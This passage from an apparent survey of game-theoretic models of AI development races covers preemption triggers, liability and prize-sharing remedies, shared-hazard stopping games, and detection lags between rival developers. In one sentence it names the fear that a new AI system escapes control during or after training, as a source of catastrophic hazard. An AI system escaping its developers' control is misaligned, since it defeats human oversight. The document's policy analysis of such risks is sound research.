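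### Whether a larger disaster deters

Tan concludes that a larger disaster widens the suicide region without deterring the race. The region widens only because the break-even level moves. As $D$ rises from 10 to 100, the countries deploy at the same state but at a greater expected loss.

The cancellation depends on two assumptions. One is that the rival is about to deploy, so that holding back doesn't prevent the disaster. Suppose instead that if a country holds back, its rival deploys with probability $q$, and otherwise nobody ever does. With $S=0$, holding back is worth $-q(1-p)D$, so the country deploys only above

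$$\frac{I+(1-q)(1-p)D}{p}.$$

With $D=100$, this level is 1.11 if the rival is certain to deploy, 2.22 if $q$ is 0.9, and 6.67 if $q$ is 0.5. A 10% chance that the rival would hold back therefore doubles the threshold, and the effect grows with $D$. Tan describes a similar effect in nuclear deterrence. If a country that does not strike first survives, as he assumes, the threshold for a first strike rises with the cost of war.

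In the model, the undercutting argument makes the rival certain to deploy, but it fails if one country can bind itself never to go first. With $D=10$, its rival would then wait until $X$ reaches 4.44. Starting from $X=1$, the country that gave up would have a value of −0.05, compared with −0.81 if it had raced, and its rival would have a value of 0.10. The country that gives up gains because it would have received the follower's payoff in the race anyway, and sooner. Tan describes coming second as a loss of sovereignty, although his equations give it no cost beyond the lost prize. Adding a fixed cost for coming second would lower the trigger, but giving up would still be better than racing, as long as the rival believed the commitment.

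The other assumption is that the two countries are equally likely to cause a disaster. Tan also considers a country that believes itself safer than its rival. If it puts its own chance of a safe deployment at $p_s$ and its rival's at $p_r$, its preemption trigger when $S=0$ is

$$\frac{I-D(p_s-p_r)}{p_s}.$$

If the country assigns 0.9 to itself and 0.85 to its rival, and $D=10$, the trigger falls from 1.11 to 0.56. If $D$ is 20 or more, the country deploys however little AGI is worth. A larger disaster now speeds up the race, because each country thinks it is rescuing the world from the other. Tan calls the extra incentive a saviour premium and cites AI company leaders who have justified competing in this way.

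A larger disaster hastens deployment when each country thinks itself the safer one, but delays it when they agree about which is safer. Suppose both accept that country 1 has a 0.9 chance of deploying safely and country 2 a 0.85 chance. Country 2 then has a reason to let country 1 go first, and with $D=10$ it wants to lead only above $1.5/0.85=1.76$. Country 1 faces no threat of preemption below that level, so it waits until then, much as the stronger firm does in Steg's model. If $D$ is 100, country 1 waits until 7.06.

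Tan also predicts that a limited AI disaster, a "warning shot", would not slow the race on its own, because it would only raise estimates of $D$, which does not affect the trigger. But such an event could also lower estimates of $p$, which does. If $p$ fell from 0.9 to 0.5, the trigger would rise from 1.11 to 2, because the prize would be less likely. Progress in safety raises $p$, which lowers the trigger and brings deployment forward. Tan assumes that $p$ rises with time spent on safety research, but he calculates the triggers as if it were fixed.

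He expects the cancellation to hold with more than two players, since $D$ still appears in every payoff. He may be right, but given Fudenberg and Tirole's finding, the trigger may no longer be where the leader's and follower's payoffs are equal.

### Liability and prize-sharing

Tan proposes two remedies that change the payoffs and compares both with the level at which the two countries' combined payoff breaks even. When $S=0$, that level is $(I+2(1-p)D)/p$, which equals 3.33 with $D=10$.

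Liability makes the leader alone pay an extra amount $D_{\text{private}}$ if its system proves unsafe. This cost doesn't cancel, and the preemption trigger becomes

$$\frac{I+(1-p)D_{\text{private}}}{(1-2S)p}.$$

With $S=0$, a liability of $2D$ raises the trigger to the joint break-even level. The leader would have to post the money before deploying, because nobody could collect it after an existential disaster. Tan concedes that no company or country could post twice the cost of global ruin, but suggests that smaller amounts would still help.

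He writes that a developer forfeits the money if it deploys without independent safety certification, whether or not a disaster follows, but in his formula it pays only with probability $1-p$. If an uncertified developer were certain to pay, the charge needed would be $2(1-p)D$, which is 2 in the example instead of 20. That is still impossibly large if $D$ is global ruin.

Prize-sharing gives the follower a larger part of the benefits, for example through a windfall clause, an agreement to distribute exceptional profits from AI. The preemption trigger reaches the joint break-even level when

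$$S^*=\frac{(1-p)D}{I+2(1-p)D}.$$

This is one third when $D$ is 10 and about 0.48 when $D$ is 100. If the follower gets half the prize or more, $F$ is above $L$ at every state, and the race becomes a war of attrition in which each country waits for the other to pay for deployment.

The remedies have different effects on the countries. A liability of $2D$ raises the leader's break-even level along with the trigger, so leading and following are still worth −1 each at the trigger, and the leader still deploys at an expected loss. Sharing one third of the prize makes both payoffs zero at 3.33, which closes the gap for each country as well as for the pair. However, sharing requires the winner to honour the agreement after winning, and Tan assumes that the winner will dominate everyone else.

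At these settings, neither remedy delays deployment until the best moment for the two countries together. Joint break-even leaves out the value of waiting, as break-even did for one country. Smooth fit for the combined payoff gives a level of 6.67. Reaching it would take a liability of 50 (five times $D$) or a follower's share of 0.42. A global disaster would also harm people outside the two countries, and counting their losses would raise these figures.

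### Restraint as a coordination problem

In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reach a different conclusion about high risk. In their model, two countries each choose once, simultaneously, between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. The first to develop AGI gets $A$ and the other gets $B$. The countries are equally likely to be first if they choose the same pace. If only one accelerates, the slower country is first with probability $w < 1/2$. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by $c$.

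When the other country keeps to the baseline pace, accelerating raises a country's expected prize by $(0.5-w)(A-B)$ but subtracts $c$ from its payoff. If the gain exceeds $c$, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country accelerates whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint. If $c$ is larger, the game is a coordination game, in which mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both equilibria. The table shows a country's expected payoff with $A=10$, $B=2$ and $w=0.3$, which make the gain from accelerating 1.6.

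| Choices | $c=1$ | $c=3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 6 | 6 |
| It accelerates alone | 6.6 | 4.6 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 3 |
| Only its rival accelerates | 3.4 | 1.4 |

The shared cost cancels here too, but only when the rival accelerates. Matching the rival is then worth 1.6 in both columns. If the rival shows restraint, a high cost makes restraint the better reply. Tan attributes the difference to the RAND model describing the choice before a race begins, whereas his own model treats the rival's acceleration as the default.

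His model has the same structure if $X$ is fixed between the preemption trigger and break-even. A country should deploy if its rival is about to, and hold back if its rival never will. Restraint fails in his model because $X$ may rise above break-even, where deploying first is worthwhile even if the rival holds back. The countries then undercut each other from that level down. If $X$ could never exceed 2.22 with $D=10$, or 12.2 with $D=100$, neither country ever deploying would also be an equilibrium. A larger disaster thus widens the range of markets in which restraint can last, although preemption at 1.11 remains an equilibrium.

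The cancellation arises because Abraham and colleagues assume that the countries lose $c$ whenever either accelerates, even if the cautious one develops AGI first. Suppose instead that they lose $c$ only if a country that accelerated develops AGI first. Restraint then reduces the risk even when the rival accelerates. With the numbers above, mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium once $c$ exceeds about 2.3. Above about 5.3, a country does better at the baseline pace whatever its rival does, so high risk ends the race without coordination. This resembles races in which a developer's own work adds to the danger and higher risk leads to earlier stopping.

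In a repeated version, AGI fails to arrive in each round with probability $m$, and the countries earn interim returns in the meantime. Let $g$ be the extra return per round when both keep to the baseline, compared with accelerating alone. If each country keeps the same pace until AGI arrives, mutual restraint is an equilibrium when

$$\frac{1-m}{m}\big[(0.5-w)(A-B)-c\big]<g.$$

With $c=1$, which made the single choice a prisoner's dilemma, $g$ must exceed 0.07 if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, 0.6 if the chance is 50%, and 5.4 if it is 90%. A developer can therefore benefit from restraint while AGI is distant but no longer benefit as it gets closer.

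## Races whose danger falls on both developers

In the preemption race with a shared disaster, the danger comes from a single deployment. *Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, describes a race in which the danger comes from continued development and lasts until both firms have stopped. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, the race never passes a certain level of technology, and that level is lower when the danger is greater.

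Both firms start with technology zero and advance by one unit a year, so a firm that has been developing for $t$ years has technology $t$. Each firm decides only when to stop, and a stop is final. A firm with technology $x$, whose rival has technology $y$, earns a profit of $\pi(x,y)$ a year, which rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. Until both firms stop, a disaster that ends both firms' profits arrives at a hazard rate $\lambda(T)$, where $T$ is the frontier, the technology of the more advanced firm. It is as if the disaster strikes when the frontier crosses an unknown threshold.

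The main quantity is the proportional gain in profit from a firm's own progress,

$$g(x,y)=\frac{1}{\pi(x,y)}\frac{\partial \pi(x,y)}{\partial x}.$$

Fudenberg and Koh assume that this gain is at least as large against a more advanced rival as against a less advanced one. They also assume that the hazard never falls as the frontier advances, and that $g-\lambda$ shrinks as a firm pulls further ahead of a rival that has stopped.

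### The ceiling as a smooth-fit condition

Suppose a firm's rival is frozen at technology $y$. Fudenberg and Koh find the firm's best stopping point by differentiating its payoff with respect to the stopping date. Smooth fit, which they don't mention, gives the same answer, as the following calculation shows.

Let $V(x)$ be the firm's value while it is still developing. The growth in its value plus its current profit must cover the required return $r$ and compensate for the hazard, so

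$$V'(x)=(r+\lambda(x))V(x)-\pi(x,y).$$

If the firm stops at $b$, the danger ends and it keeps a profit stream worth $\pi(b,y)/r$. Continuous fit requires $V(b)=\pi(b,y)/r$, and the equation then gives $V'(b)=\lambda(b)\pi(b,y)/r$. The payoff from stopping has slope $g(b,y)\pi(b,y)/r$. Smooth fit makes the two slopes equal, which leaves

$$g(b,y)=\lambda(b).$$

Developing for a further time $dt$ raises all future profits by a proportion $g\,dt$ and destroys them all with probability $\lambda\,dt$. The gain and the expected loss are both fractions of the same profit stream, so the discount rate cancels. Because $g-\lambda$ is assumed to fall as the firm pulls ahead, there is only one solution, and it is a maximum.

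Smooth fit holds even though technology moves without randomness, because technology rises at a constant speed and enters the stopping region as soon as it reaches the boundary. The disaster is random, but it only ends the race and doesn't change technology's direction. In the earlier withdrawal example with incidents, revenue also moved steadily, but away from the stopping region, and smooth fit failed.

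*The right time to sell a stock* finds the same dependence on direction for a share price that switches at random between two steady trends. Smooth fit holds at the selling level for the slower trend if that trend is upward, and fails there if it is downward.

As long as the rival's frozen level $y$ is low, the boundary $b$ lies ahead of it. As $y$ rises, the gap closes. The ceiling $T^*$ is the level at which the gap reaches zero, so that a firm level with its rival would stop at once even if it expected the rival to stay frozen:

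$$g(T^*,T^*)=\lambda(T^*).$$

If the hazard is already at least as large as the gain when the race begins, the ceiling is zero.

### A contest for market share

In Fudenberg and Koh's leading example, a firm's profit is its share of a market whose value to it grows with its own technology:

$$\pi(x,y)=e^{\beta x}\,\frac{e^{\gamma x}}{e^{\gamma x}+e^{\gamma y}}.$$

The share sensitivity $\gamma$ measures how strongly a technological lead attracts customers. The proportional gain is $\beta$ plus $\gamma$ times the rival's current share, so it is $\beta+\gamma/2$ when the firms are level. The hazard is $\lambda_0e^{\kappa T}$. One of their parameter sets is $\beta=0.3$, $\gamma=1$, $\lambda_0=0.2$, $\kappa=0.4$ and $r=0.1$. If time is measured in years and profits in billions of dollars, each firm starts with $0.5 billion a year.

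At the start, a firm level with its rival gains 0.8 a year from progress and faces a hazard of 0.2. The hazard reaches 0.8 when $e^{0.4T}=4$, so the ceiling is $2.5\ln 4\approx3.47$ years.

If the rival stays at 2, the firm's stopping boundary is 2.79. At 2.4 the gain is 0.70 and the hazard is 0.52, so the firm should continue. At 3.2 it should stop, because the hazard has risen to 0.72 and the gain has fallen to 0.53 now that the firm has most of the customers.

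The hazard accumulated on the way to the ceiling is $(0.8-0.2)/0.4=1.5$, so a disaster happens before 3.47 with probability $1-e^{-1.5}$, or 78%.

Smooth fit also gives the stopping level that would be best for the two firms together. If they could commit to stopping at the same moment, a further advance would raise each firm's profit by only 0.3 a year, because the gains in market share cancel. Matching the slope of this joint stopping payoff gives $\lambda=0.3$ and a common stop at 1.01, with a 22% chance of disaster. Each firm would then be worth 5.27 at the start of the race, compared with 5.00 if both stopped immediately and 3.64 if both went to the ceiling. Relative to stopping immediately, each firm therefore loses more by racing to the ceiling (1.36) than it could gain from the best common stop (0.27). The smooth-fit condition for a firm acting alone is different because that firm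 also counts the customers it takes from its rival.

### Why the race stays between a floor and the ceiling

The proof that no equilibrium passes the ceiling works backward from the last firm to stop. Suppose the frontier is at 3.47 and one firm has already stopped, there or earlier. The remaining firm gains no more from further progress than it would against a level rival, and the hazard already matches the gain against a level rival, so the firm stops at once.

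Now suppose both firms are still developing at 3.47. If one stops, the other sees this and, by the previous step, stops too. Either firm can therefore secure the payoff from a joint stop. If it continues, it can't do better than it would against a rival that stayed at 3.47, because any further progress by the rival lowers the firm's profit and may prolong the danger. Even against such a rival, continuing is worse than stopping, so both firms stop. Fudenberg and Koh note that the argument extends to more than two firms, since each stop reduces the number of firms still developing.

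In equilibrium, the race also never ends below a floor, which is the level $T$ at which a firm would stop if its rival had never left the starting point, where $g(T,0)=\lambda(T)$. In the example, the floor is about 1.91. An actual rival is at or beyond the starting point, so the last firm still advancing gains at least as much from progress as it would in that case, and it won't stop earlier. The race could end below the floor only if both firms stopped at the same moment, but either would then do better to continue a little longer and become the only firm still advancing.

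Fudenberg and Koh call the firm that defines the floor a monopolist. The label is misleading in the market-share contest, because that firm is still taking customers from a rival with outdated technology. A firm that already had the whole market would gain only 0.3 a year from progress and would stop at 1.01. Competition for customers therefore raises even the lowest possible equilibrium well above the point where a true monopolist would stop. The chance of a disaster before the frontier reaches the floor is 44%.

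### Stopping together or one at a time

Between these limits, in any equilibrium the firms either stop together at the ceiling or stop at different times, both below it. They can't stop together below the ceiling, because each would want to outlast the other. It also can't be that one stops early while the other continues to the ceiling. The early stopper would prefer to continue to the ceiling too, because that would improve its market position without extending the danger.

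The payoffs from stopping first and second determine which of these happens. The table shows these payoffs for the example, calculated from the formulas above assuming the remaining firm responds optimally.

| First stop (years) | Rival's stop (years) | First stopper's payoff $L$ ($ billion) | Second stopper's payoff $F$ ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.91 | 1.04 | 8.46 |
| 1 | 2.33 | 1.87 | 7.07 |
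| 2 | 2.79 | 2.68 | 5.58 |
| 3 | 3.26 | 3.38 | 4.19 |
| 3.47 | 3.47 | 3.64 | 3.64 |

$F$ is above $L$ until the ceiling, so each firm prefers the other to stop first. A firm that stops at the start loses most of its customers and still faces nearly two more years of danger.

Fudenberg and Koh prove that every equilibrium stops at the ceiling if and only if

$$L(T^*)>L(s)\quad\text{for every } s<T^*.$$

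The condition holds here because $L$ rises throughout. A firm that plans to stop at 2 expects 2.68. It does better by holding out to the ceiling, because it then gets more than 3.64 if its rival stops first at some later date, and 3.64 if both reach the ceiling.

When $L$ doesn't rise steadily, the proof needs a chain of threats. Suppose firm 1 is willing to stop at $s_0$ although stopping at the ceiling would give it a higher payoff. Firm 2 must then sometimes stop first at a later date $s_1$ at which even the second stopper's payoff, $F(s_1)$, is no higher than $L(s_0)$. Since $L(s_1)$ is lower still, firm 2 will stop at $s_1$ only if firm 1 sometimes stops at an even later and worse date, and so on. The dates rise towards a limit while the payoffs fall. If the limit is below the ceiling, $L$ and $F$ would have to be equal there, but they are equal only at the ceiling. If the limit is the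 ceiling, the payoffs would have to fall to $L(T^*)$, but $L(T^*)$ is higher than the payoff at which the chain began.

No equilibrium reaches the ceiling if a firm would do better by stopping first at some earlier point. This happens when market share is very sensitive to technology. With $\gamma=3$, the ceiling is 5.49, and a disaster is 98% likely to happen before the firms reach it. Racing to the ceiling is worth 1.90 to each firm. In one equilibrium, one firm stops at about 3.9 and its rival at about 4.2. The first firm's market share falls from 50% to about 26%, but the outcome is worth 2.12 to it because the danger ends sooner. The outcome is worth about 3.4 to the rival. Swapping the firms gives another equilibrium.

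### The effect of more danger and more rivalry

Raising the hazard lowers both the floor and the ceiling. The table keeps the other parameters fixed, with $\gamma=1$.

| Initial hazard $\lambda_0$ | Floor | Ceiling | Chance of disaster if both stop at the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.09 | 5.20 | 83% |
| 0.2 | 1.91 | 3.47 | 78% |
| 0.4 | 0.94 | 1.73 | 63% |
| 0.6 | 0.39 | 0.72 | 39% |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

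More dangerous technology makes a disaster less likely in this race. In every row, the firms continue until the hazard reaches 0.8, so a higher starting hazard leaves less time before they stop. If the hazard doesn't grow, there is no ceiling when it is below 0.8, and the firms stop immediately when it is 0.8 or more.

These results require both firms to know the hazard. If they underestimate it, they have less reason to stop. For example, if they believe that it starts at 0.1 when it starts at 0.2, they will continue to 5.20 instead of 3.47, and the chance of disaster rises from 78% to 97%.

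Rivalry works in the other direction. With the initial hazard back at 0.2:

| Share sensitivity $\gamma$ | Floor | Ceiling | Stops in equilibrium | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.01 | 1.01 | both at 1.01 | 22% |
| 0.5 | 1.95 | 2.53 | both at 2.53 | 58% |
| 1 | 1.91 | 3.47 | both at 3.47 | 78% |
| 3 | 1.38 | 5.49 | about 3.9 and 4.2 | 89% |

The ceiling depends on how much a firm gains when it is level with its rival, so it rises steadily with $\gamma$. The floor depends on the gain against a rival stuck at zero. It first rises, because a lead attracts more customers, and then falls, because a firm with a strong enough lead soon has nearly all the customers and can gain little more.

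A more valuable market can shorten the race. In another of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the firms sell the same product, and better technology lowers their costs. With a constant hazard of 0.5, the formula gives a ceiling of 0.59 when the highest price any customer would pay is 5 times the initial production cost, and 0.12 when it is 8 times that cost. Firms in the more valuable market already have wide profit margins, so lower costs add proportionally less to their profits, while a disaster would still destroy everything.

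### Whether risk deters

In Tan's model, a larger disaster doesn't move the preemption trigger, because a country that doesn't deploy at the trigger expects its rival to deploy a moment later, so holding back removes none of the danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, more danger brings an earlier stop, because a firm that stops at the ceiling expects its rival to see this and stop too, which ends the danger for both.

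Tan's cancellation holds again if the rival does not respond to the firm's choice. Suppose the rival will develop forever whatever the firm does. At each later date $s$, if no disaster has happened by then, the firm earns $\pi(t,s)$ if it stopped at $t$ and $\pi(s,s)$, which is higher, if it continued. The chance that no disaster has happened by $s$ is the same either way, so continuing is better however large the hazard is.

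The two models also measure risk differently. Tan varies the cost of a disaster, while Fudenberg and Koh vary its probability and fix the cost at each firm's future profits. To compare them directly, suppose a disaster also costs each firm a fixed amount $D$. Another moment of development then risks $\pi/r+D$ instead of $\pi/r$, and the condition for the ceiling becomes

$$g(T^*,T^*)=\lambda(T^*)\left(1+\frac{rD}{\pi(T^*,T^*)}\right).$$

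With the original parameters, the ceiling falls from 3.47 to 2.50 if $D$ is $5 billion, each firm's value if both stopped at the start. If $D$ is $15 billion or more, both firms stop immediately. The size of the disaster therefore also deters the firms, as long as each firm's stopping causes the other to stop.

When one firm stops at the ceiling, its rival stops too, even without having promised to, because it has nothing to gain by continuing. Below the ceiling, the rival responds more slowly and the first to stop loses more. A firm that stops at 2 loses customers until its rival follows at 2.79. Deterrence therefore limits the race, but not to the level that would be best for both firms. Even this limit can fail if a firm is slow to learn that the other has stopped, or doubts that the other would respond to its own stop.

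Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that firms are more likely to deploy prematurely when their technologies are more closely correlated. This fits the logic of Tan's cancellation, since a firm gains little safety by waiting if the danger is the same whichever firm deploys first.

### Danger that remains after development stops

*Racing to Ruin* models danger as coming only from developing technology, not from using it. This fits the fear that a new system will escape control during or soon after its training, but it fits misuse less well. Fudenberg and Koh mention that AI systems beyond some threshold could enable someone to build a deadly pathogen. If both firms stopped just past such a threshold but kept selling their systems, the danger would continue.

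Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates two sources of danger. State hazard comes from having a model of a given capability in use and accumulates with time. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model and accumulates with each gain in capability. Pausing development ends only the step hazard. In the baseline, Gan assumes rather than estimates that the two contribute equally to the danger of full-speed development.

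In an appendix, Fudenberg and Koh consider the opposite extreme, in which the hazard stays forever at the highest level the frontier reached. A firm that stops at $b$ then keeps profits worth only $\pi(b,y)/(r+\lambda(b))$. Repeating the smooth-fit calculation with this payoff gives the condition they derive for the ceiling:

$$g(T^*,T^*)=\frac{\lambda'(T^*)}{r+\lambda(T^*)}.$$

Stopping now only keeps the hazard from rising and no longer removes it. In the market-share example, the right-hand side is always below 0.4, while the gain is 0.8, so there is no ceiling. If the hazard grew faster, with $\kappa=1$, the ceiling would be 0.69, lower than the 1.39 that applies when the danger ends with development. Lasting danger can therefore prolong or shorten the race, depending on how much each further advance increases the danger.

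For cases in between, suppose a fraction $\theta$ of the hazard remains after both firms stop. The same calculation gives

$$g(T^*,T^*)=(1-\theta)\lambda(T^*)+\frac{\theta\lambda'(T^*)}{r+\theta\lambda(T^*)}.$$

With the original parameters, the ceiling is 3.47 when nothing remains, 3.87 when half remains and about 7.6 when 90% remains. Gan's even split between the two sources would raise the ceiling only modestly. The result fails only when nearly all the danger comes from systems already in use.

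Assuming that the hazard never declines is probably too pessimistic, because safety research can continue after development stops. In Gan's calibration, a year of such research cuts the hazard at any given capability to about 36% of what it was. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let the danger depend on how far the frontier is ahead of a steadily rising safety threshold, so existing systems remain dangerous during a pause until safety catches up. Greater danger still favours restraint in that model, because it is no longer an equilibrium for both firms to race at full speed once the hazard is high enough.

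The other specification in the appendix to *Racing to Ruin* makes two active firms more dangerous than one. The ceiling then depends on the hazard from a single firm, because the backward argument starts with the last firm still developing, which faces only the danger it creates. If each firm contributes half of the hazard in the example, the ceiling rises from 3.47 to 5.20, although the total danger while both are developing is unchanged. The firms may stop before they reach the ceiling.

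Gan finds a similar gap between private and shared danger when three labs each choose how much of their computing power to devote to research. Each lab counts only its own share of the hazard that its speed adds. The race runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every field. Gan takes its length, 18 months, and its 75% chance of catastrophe as inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then calculates that a common limit on research would stretch the race to 69 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe to about 4%. Most of the difference comes from the contest for the commercial prize, not from each lab's neglect of the danger to the others.

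## When developers cannot see each other's stops or the state of the race

The results so far assume that both developers see the state $X$ without error and learn of each other's stops immediately. The second assumption is more realistic for some kinds of stop than for others. A release is public, and a rival notices when a company leaves the market because it gains that company's customers. But a company can stop development unnoticed while it keeps selling the same products. A developer may also be unsure what kind of competitor it faces, and both may be unsure how capable or dangerous the technology is.

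Each of these gaps breaks a different step in finding the boundaries.

| What is hidden | Step that fails | What has to replace $X$ |
|---|---|---|
| The rival's stop | A developer's value no longer meets $F$ when the rival stops, because the developer doesn't yet know that it is alone | $X$ and the probability that the rival has already stopped |
| The rival's type or existence | The rival has no single boundary in $X$ that a developer can take as given | $X$ and a belief about the rival |
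| The state itself | A developer can't compare values and slopes at an $X$ that it doesn't know | An estimate of the state and, if estimates are private, a belief about the rival's estimate |

### A stop that the rival learns of late

In the second half of *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh let news of a stop reach the rival at rate $\omega$, so the detection lag averages $1/\omega$. The news is conclusive but doesn't include the date of the stop. A developer who has heard nothing can't be sure whether the rival is still developing or has stopped and the news hasn't arrived yet.

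Suppose the rival stops at a constant rate $h$ and news of a stop arrives at rate $\omega$. Let $q$ be the probability that the rival has already stopped, given that no news has arrived. By Bayes' rule, $q$ changes at the rate $(1-q)(h-\omega q)$, so it rises from zero towards $h/\omega$ if $h$ is below $\omega$. With $h=1$ and $\omega=12$ a year, a developer that hears nothing eventually puts the chance of a hidden stop at about 8%. News makes $q$ jump to one. By the regularity criterion for smooth fit, the slopes should match at a level that $q$ drifts into without news, while only continuous fit should hold at a level that $q$ can cross only when news arrives.

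Fudenberg and Koh's main example has a constant hazard $\lambda$. A developer's own progress raises its profit at a rate $\alpha$, and its rival's progress erodes that profit at a rate $\beta$. The hazard exceeds $\alpha$, so the ceiling under immediate observation is zero and both would stop at once. (They also require $r>\alpha-\beta$, which their own numbers violate, but the formulas below don't need it.)

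All values here are per dollar of current annual profit. If both developers race forever, profits grow at $\alpha-\beta$ until the disaster, and each developer is worth

$$V_R=\int_0^\infty e^{-(r+\lambda-\alpha+\beta)t}\,dt=\frac{1}{r+\lambda-\alpha+\beta}.$$

Now suppose one developer stops and its rival continues until it hears. The first developer's profit shrinks at the rate $\beta$, and the danger continues. When the news arrives, the rival stops too, and each remaining dollar of annual profit is worth $1/r$. Stopping first is therefore worth

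$$V_S(\omega)=\int_0^\infty e^{-(r+\lambda+\beta+\omega)t}\Big(1+\frac{\omega}{r}\Big)dt=\frac{r+\omega}{r\,(r+\lambda+\beta+\omega)}.$$

The two values are equal at the critical detection rate

$$\bar\omega=\frac{r\alpha}{\lambda-\alpha+\beta}.$$

With $r=0.1$, $\lambda=1$, $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.25$, this is 1/15. Taking the time unit to be a year from here on, neither developer gains by stopping first if the mean lag is longer than 15 years. Racing forever is then an equilibrium, and it makes disaster certain. Stopping together immediately is also an equilibrium, and it is worth 10 to each developer, compared with 1.18 for racing forever.

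A lag of 15 years is very long when the average wait for a disaster is one year, so at the critical rate the news has only about a 6% chance of arriving before the disaster. Even that small chance makes stopping first as good as racing, because a stop by both sides would save so much. A higher hazard or faster erosion lowers the critical rate further. Erosion has this effect because a developer that races suffers it until the disaster, while one that stops suffers it only until its rival finds out. A larger gain from progress or a higher discount rate raises the critical rate.

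The danger of an endless race also depends on the hazard staying bounded. In the earlier market-share example, slow detection can prolong the race but can't make it endless, because the hazard grows without limit and stopping first eventually becomes better than racing forever at any detection rate above zero.

### How far the race overshoots

Even with fast detection, each developer would rather stop second. A developer that keeps going beside a rival that has already stopped, and stops when it hears, is worth

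$$V_W(\omega)=\frac{r+\omega}{r\,(r+\lambda-\alpha+\omega)},$$

which is more than $V_S(\omega)$ because its profit grows during the lag instead of shrinking. The race becomes a war of attrition and can run past the ceiling.

Fudenberg and Koh limit this overshoot by comparing what a developer can secure with what delay costs. By stopping alone, it secures almost the value of a joint stop, and the shortfall is proportional to $1/\omega$. Meanwhile, every moment in which both continue past the ceiling costs both of them, at a rate that doesn't shrink as detection improves. A developer won't accept an expected cost of delay greater than the shortfall, so the expected delay before the first stop is also of order $1/\omega$. The second developer then takes another $1/\omega$ on average to hear of it. Past the ceiling, let $\Lambda$ be the largest possible sum of hazard and erosion, and $\kappa$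 the smallest rate of erosion between level rivals. In every equilibrium, the expected overshoot is at most

$$\frac1\omega+\frac{e\Lambda}{\kappa(\omega-\omega_{\text{cap}})},\qquad \omega_{\text{cap}}=\frac{e\Lambda(r+\Lambda)}{\kappa},$$

provided $\omega$ exceeds $\omega_{\text{cap}}$. In the example, $\omega_{\text{cap}}$ is about 18, so the bound applies only to mean lags under 20 days. For a lag of a week it allows an overshoot of five months.

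The example's exact payoffs give a tighter limit. Let $T$ be the time until the first stop. While both are developing, neither can expect more than $V_R+(1/r-V_R)\,\mathbb{E}[e^{-T/V_R}]$, which is what it would get if the other stopped at the same moment. Each must also expect at least $V_S(\omega)$, or it would stop now. Both conditions hold at every date before the first stop. The slowest pattern of stopping that satisfies them has a constant rate, and its mean delay is

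$$\mathbb{E}[T]=\frac{V_R\,(1/r-V_S(\omega))}{V_S(\omega)-V_R}.$$

Adding the second developer's lag gives the last column of the table.

| Mean detection lag | Value of stopping first | Value of stopping second | Upper limit on expected overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4.68 | 6.88 | 2.8 years |
| 3 months | 7.66 | 8.91 | 8 months |
| 1 month | 9.06 | 9.60 | 2.7 months |
| 1 week | 9.77 | 9.90 | 19 days |

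At a hazard rate of 1 per year, a one-month lag adds at most a 20% chance of disaster, and a one-week lag adds at most 5%. Both lags are hundreds of times shorter than the critical lag, but they still matter when the technology is this dangerous.

### A rival that may never stop

A developer may also doubt that its rival would respond to a stop. Fudenberg and Koh add this doubt to the same example by making each developer either "rational", with the payoffs above, or "crazy", meaning that it never stops. If $p$ is the probability that a rival is rational, the odds that it is rational are $\ell=p/(1-p)$.

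A developer that stops first is betting on its rival. If the rival is rational, the developer gains $V_S(\omega)-V_R$. If not, it loses $V_R-V_S(0)$, which is 0.44 in the example. It will go first only if

$$\ell\ge\bar\ell=\frac{V_R-V_S(0)}{V_S(\omega)-V_R}.$$

The developers could instead agree to stop on the same date. Each is then tempted to keep going until it has confirmation that the other really stopped. Against a rational rival, waiting for confirmation costs $1/r-V_W(\omega)$. Against one that never stops, it saves the same 0.44. The agreement holds only if

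$$\ell\ge\underline\ell=\frac{V_R-V_S(0)}{1/r-V_W(\omega)}.$$

When $\underline\ell$ is below $\bar\ell$, the two thresholds divide the level of trust, $\ell$, into three regions. Below $\underline\ell$, rational developers race forever in every equilibrium. Between the thresholds, an immediate joint stop and an endless race are both equilibria. Above $\bar\ell$, the endless race is not an equilibrium, and the probability that two rational developers never stop is at most $(\bar\ell/\ell)^2$.

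Faster news makes stopping first more attractive, because a rational rival responds sooner. It also means a developer loses less by waiting for confirmation, which undermines an agreed date. The table shows both effects at odds of 0.09. Each kind of stopping works only if its entry in the table is at least 0.44.

| Detection rate per year | Odds × gain from going first | Odds × cost of waiting for confirmation | Equilibria |
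|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.11 | 0.50 | Joint stop or endless race |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.28 | Endless race only |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.17 | Endless race ruled out |

As monitoring improves, the joint stop fails once the detection rate passes about 0.43, but going first does not become worthwhile until the rate reaches about 1.79. Between these rates, the developers cannot coordinate in either way.

The example assumes that each developer is very pessimistic about its rival, since odds of 0.09 mean only an 8% chance that the rival is rational. If both are right, there is a 99% probability that at least one of them never stops, in which case disaster is certain whatever the other does. The recovery at high detection rates is weak. At a detection rate of 2, the bound still allows a probability as high as 90% that two rational developers race forever, and with instant detection it allows 30%.

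The reversal happens only when $p$ is between about 7% and 12%. At even odds, the endless race is ruled out once the mean lag is below about seven years. But the range of $p$ depends heavily on the hazard, and shifts to between 34% and 42% when the hazard is 0.6, only slightly above the gain of 0.5. Monitoring is therefore most likely to backfire when the developers only just prefer a joint stop to further progress.

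Doubt about the rival does more damage than delay. Enough distrust makes racing the only equilibrium, while the joint stop always remains an equilibrium if the only problem is delay.

### A rival that may not exist

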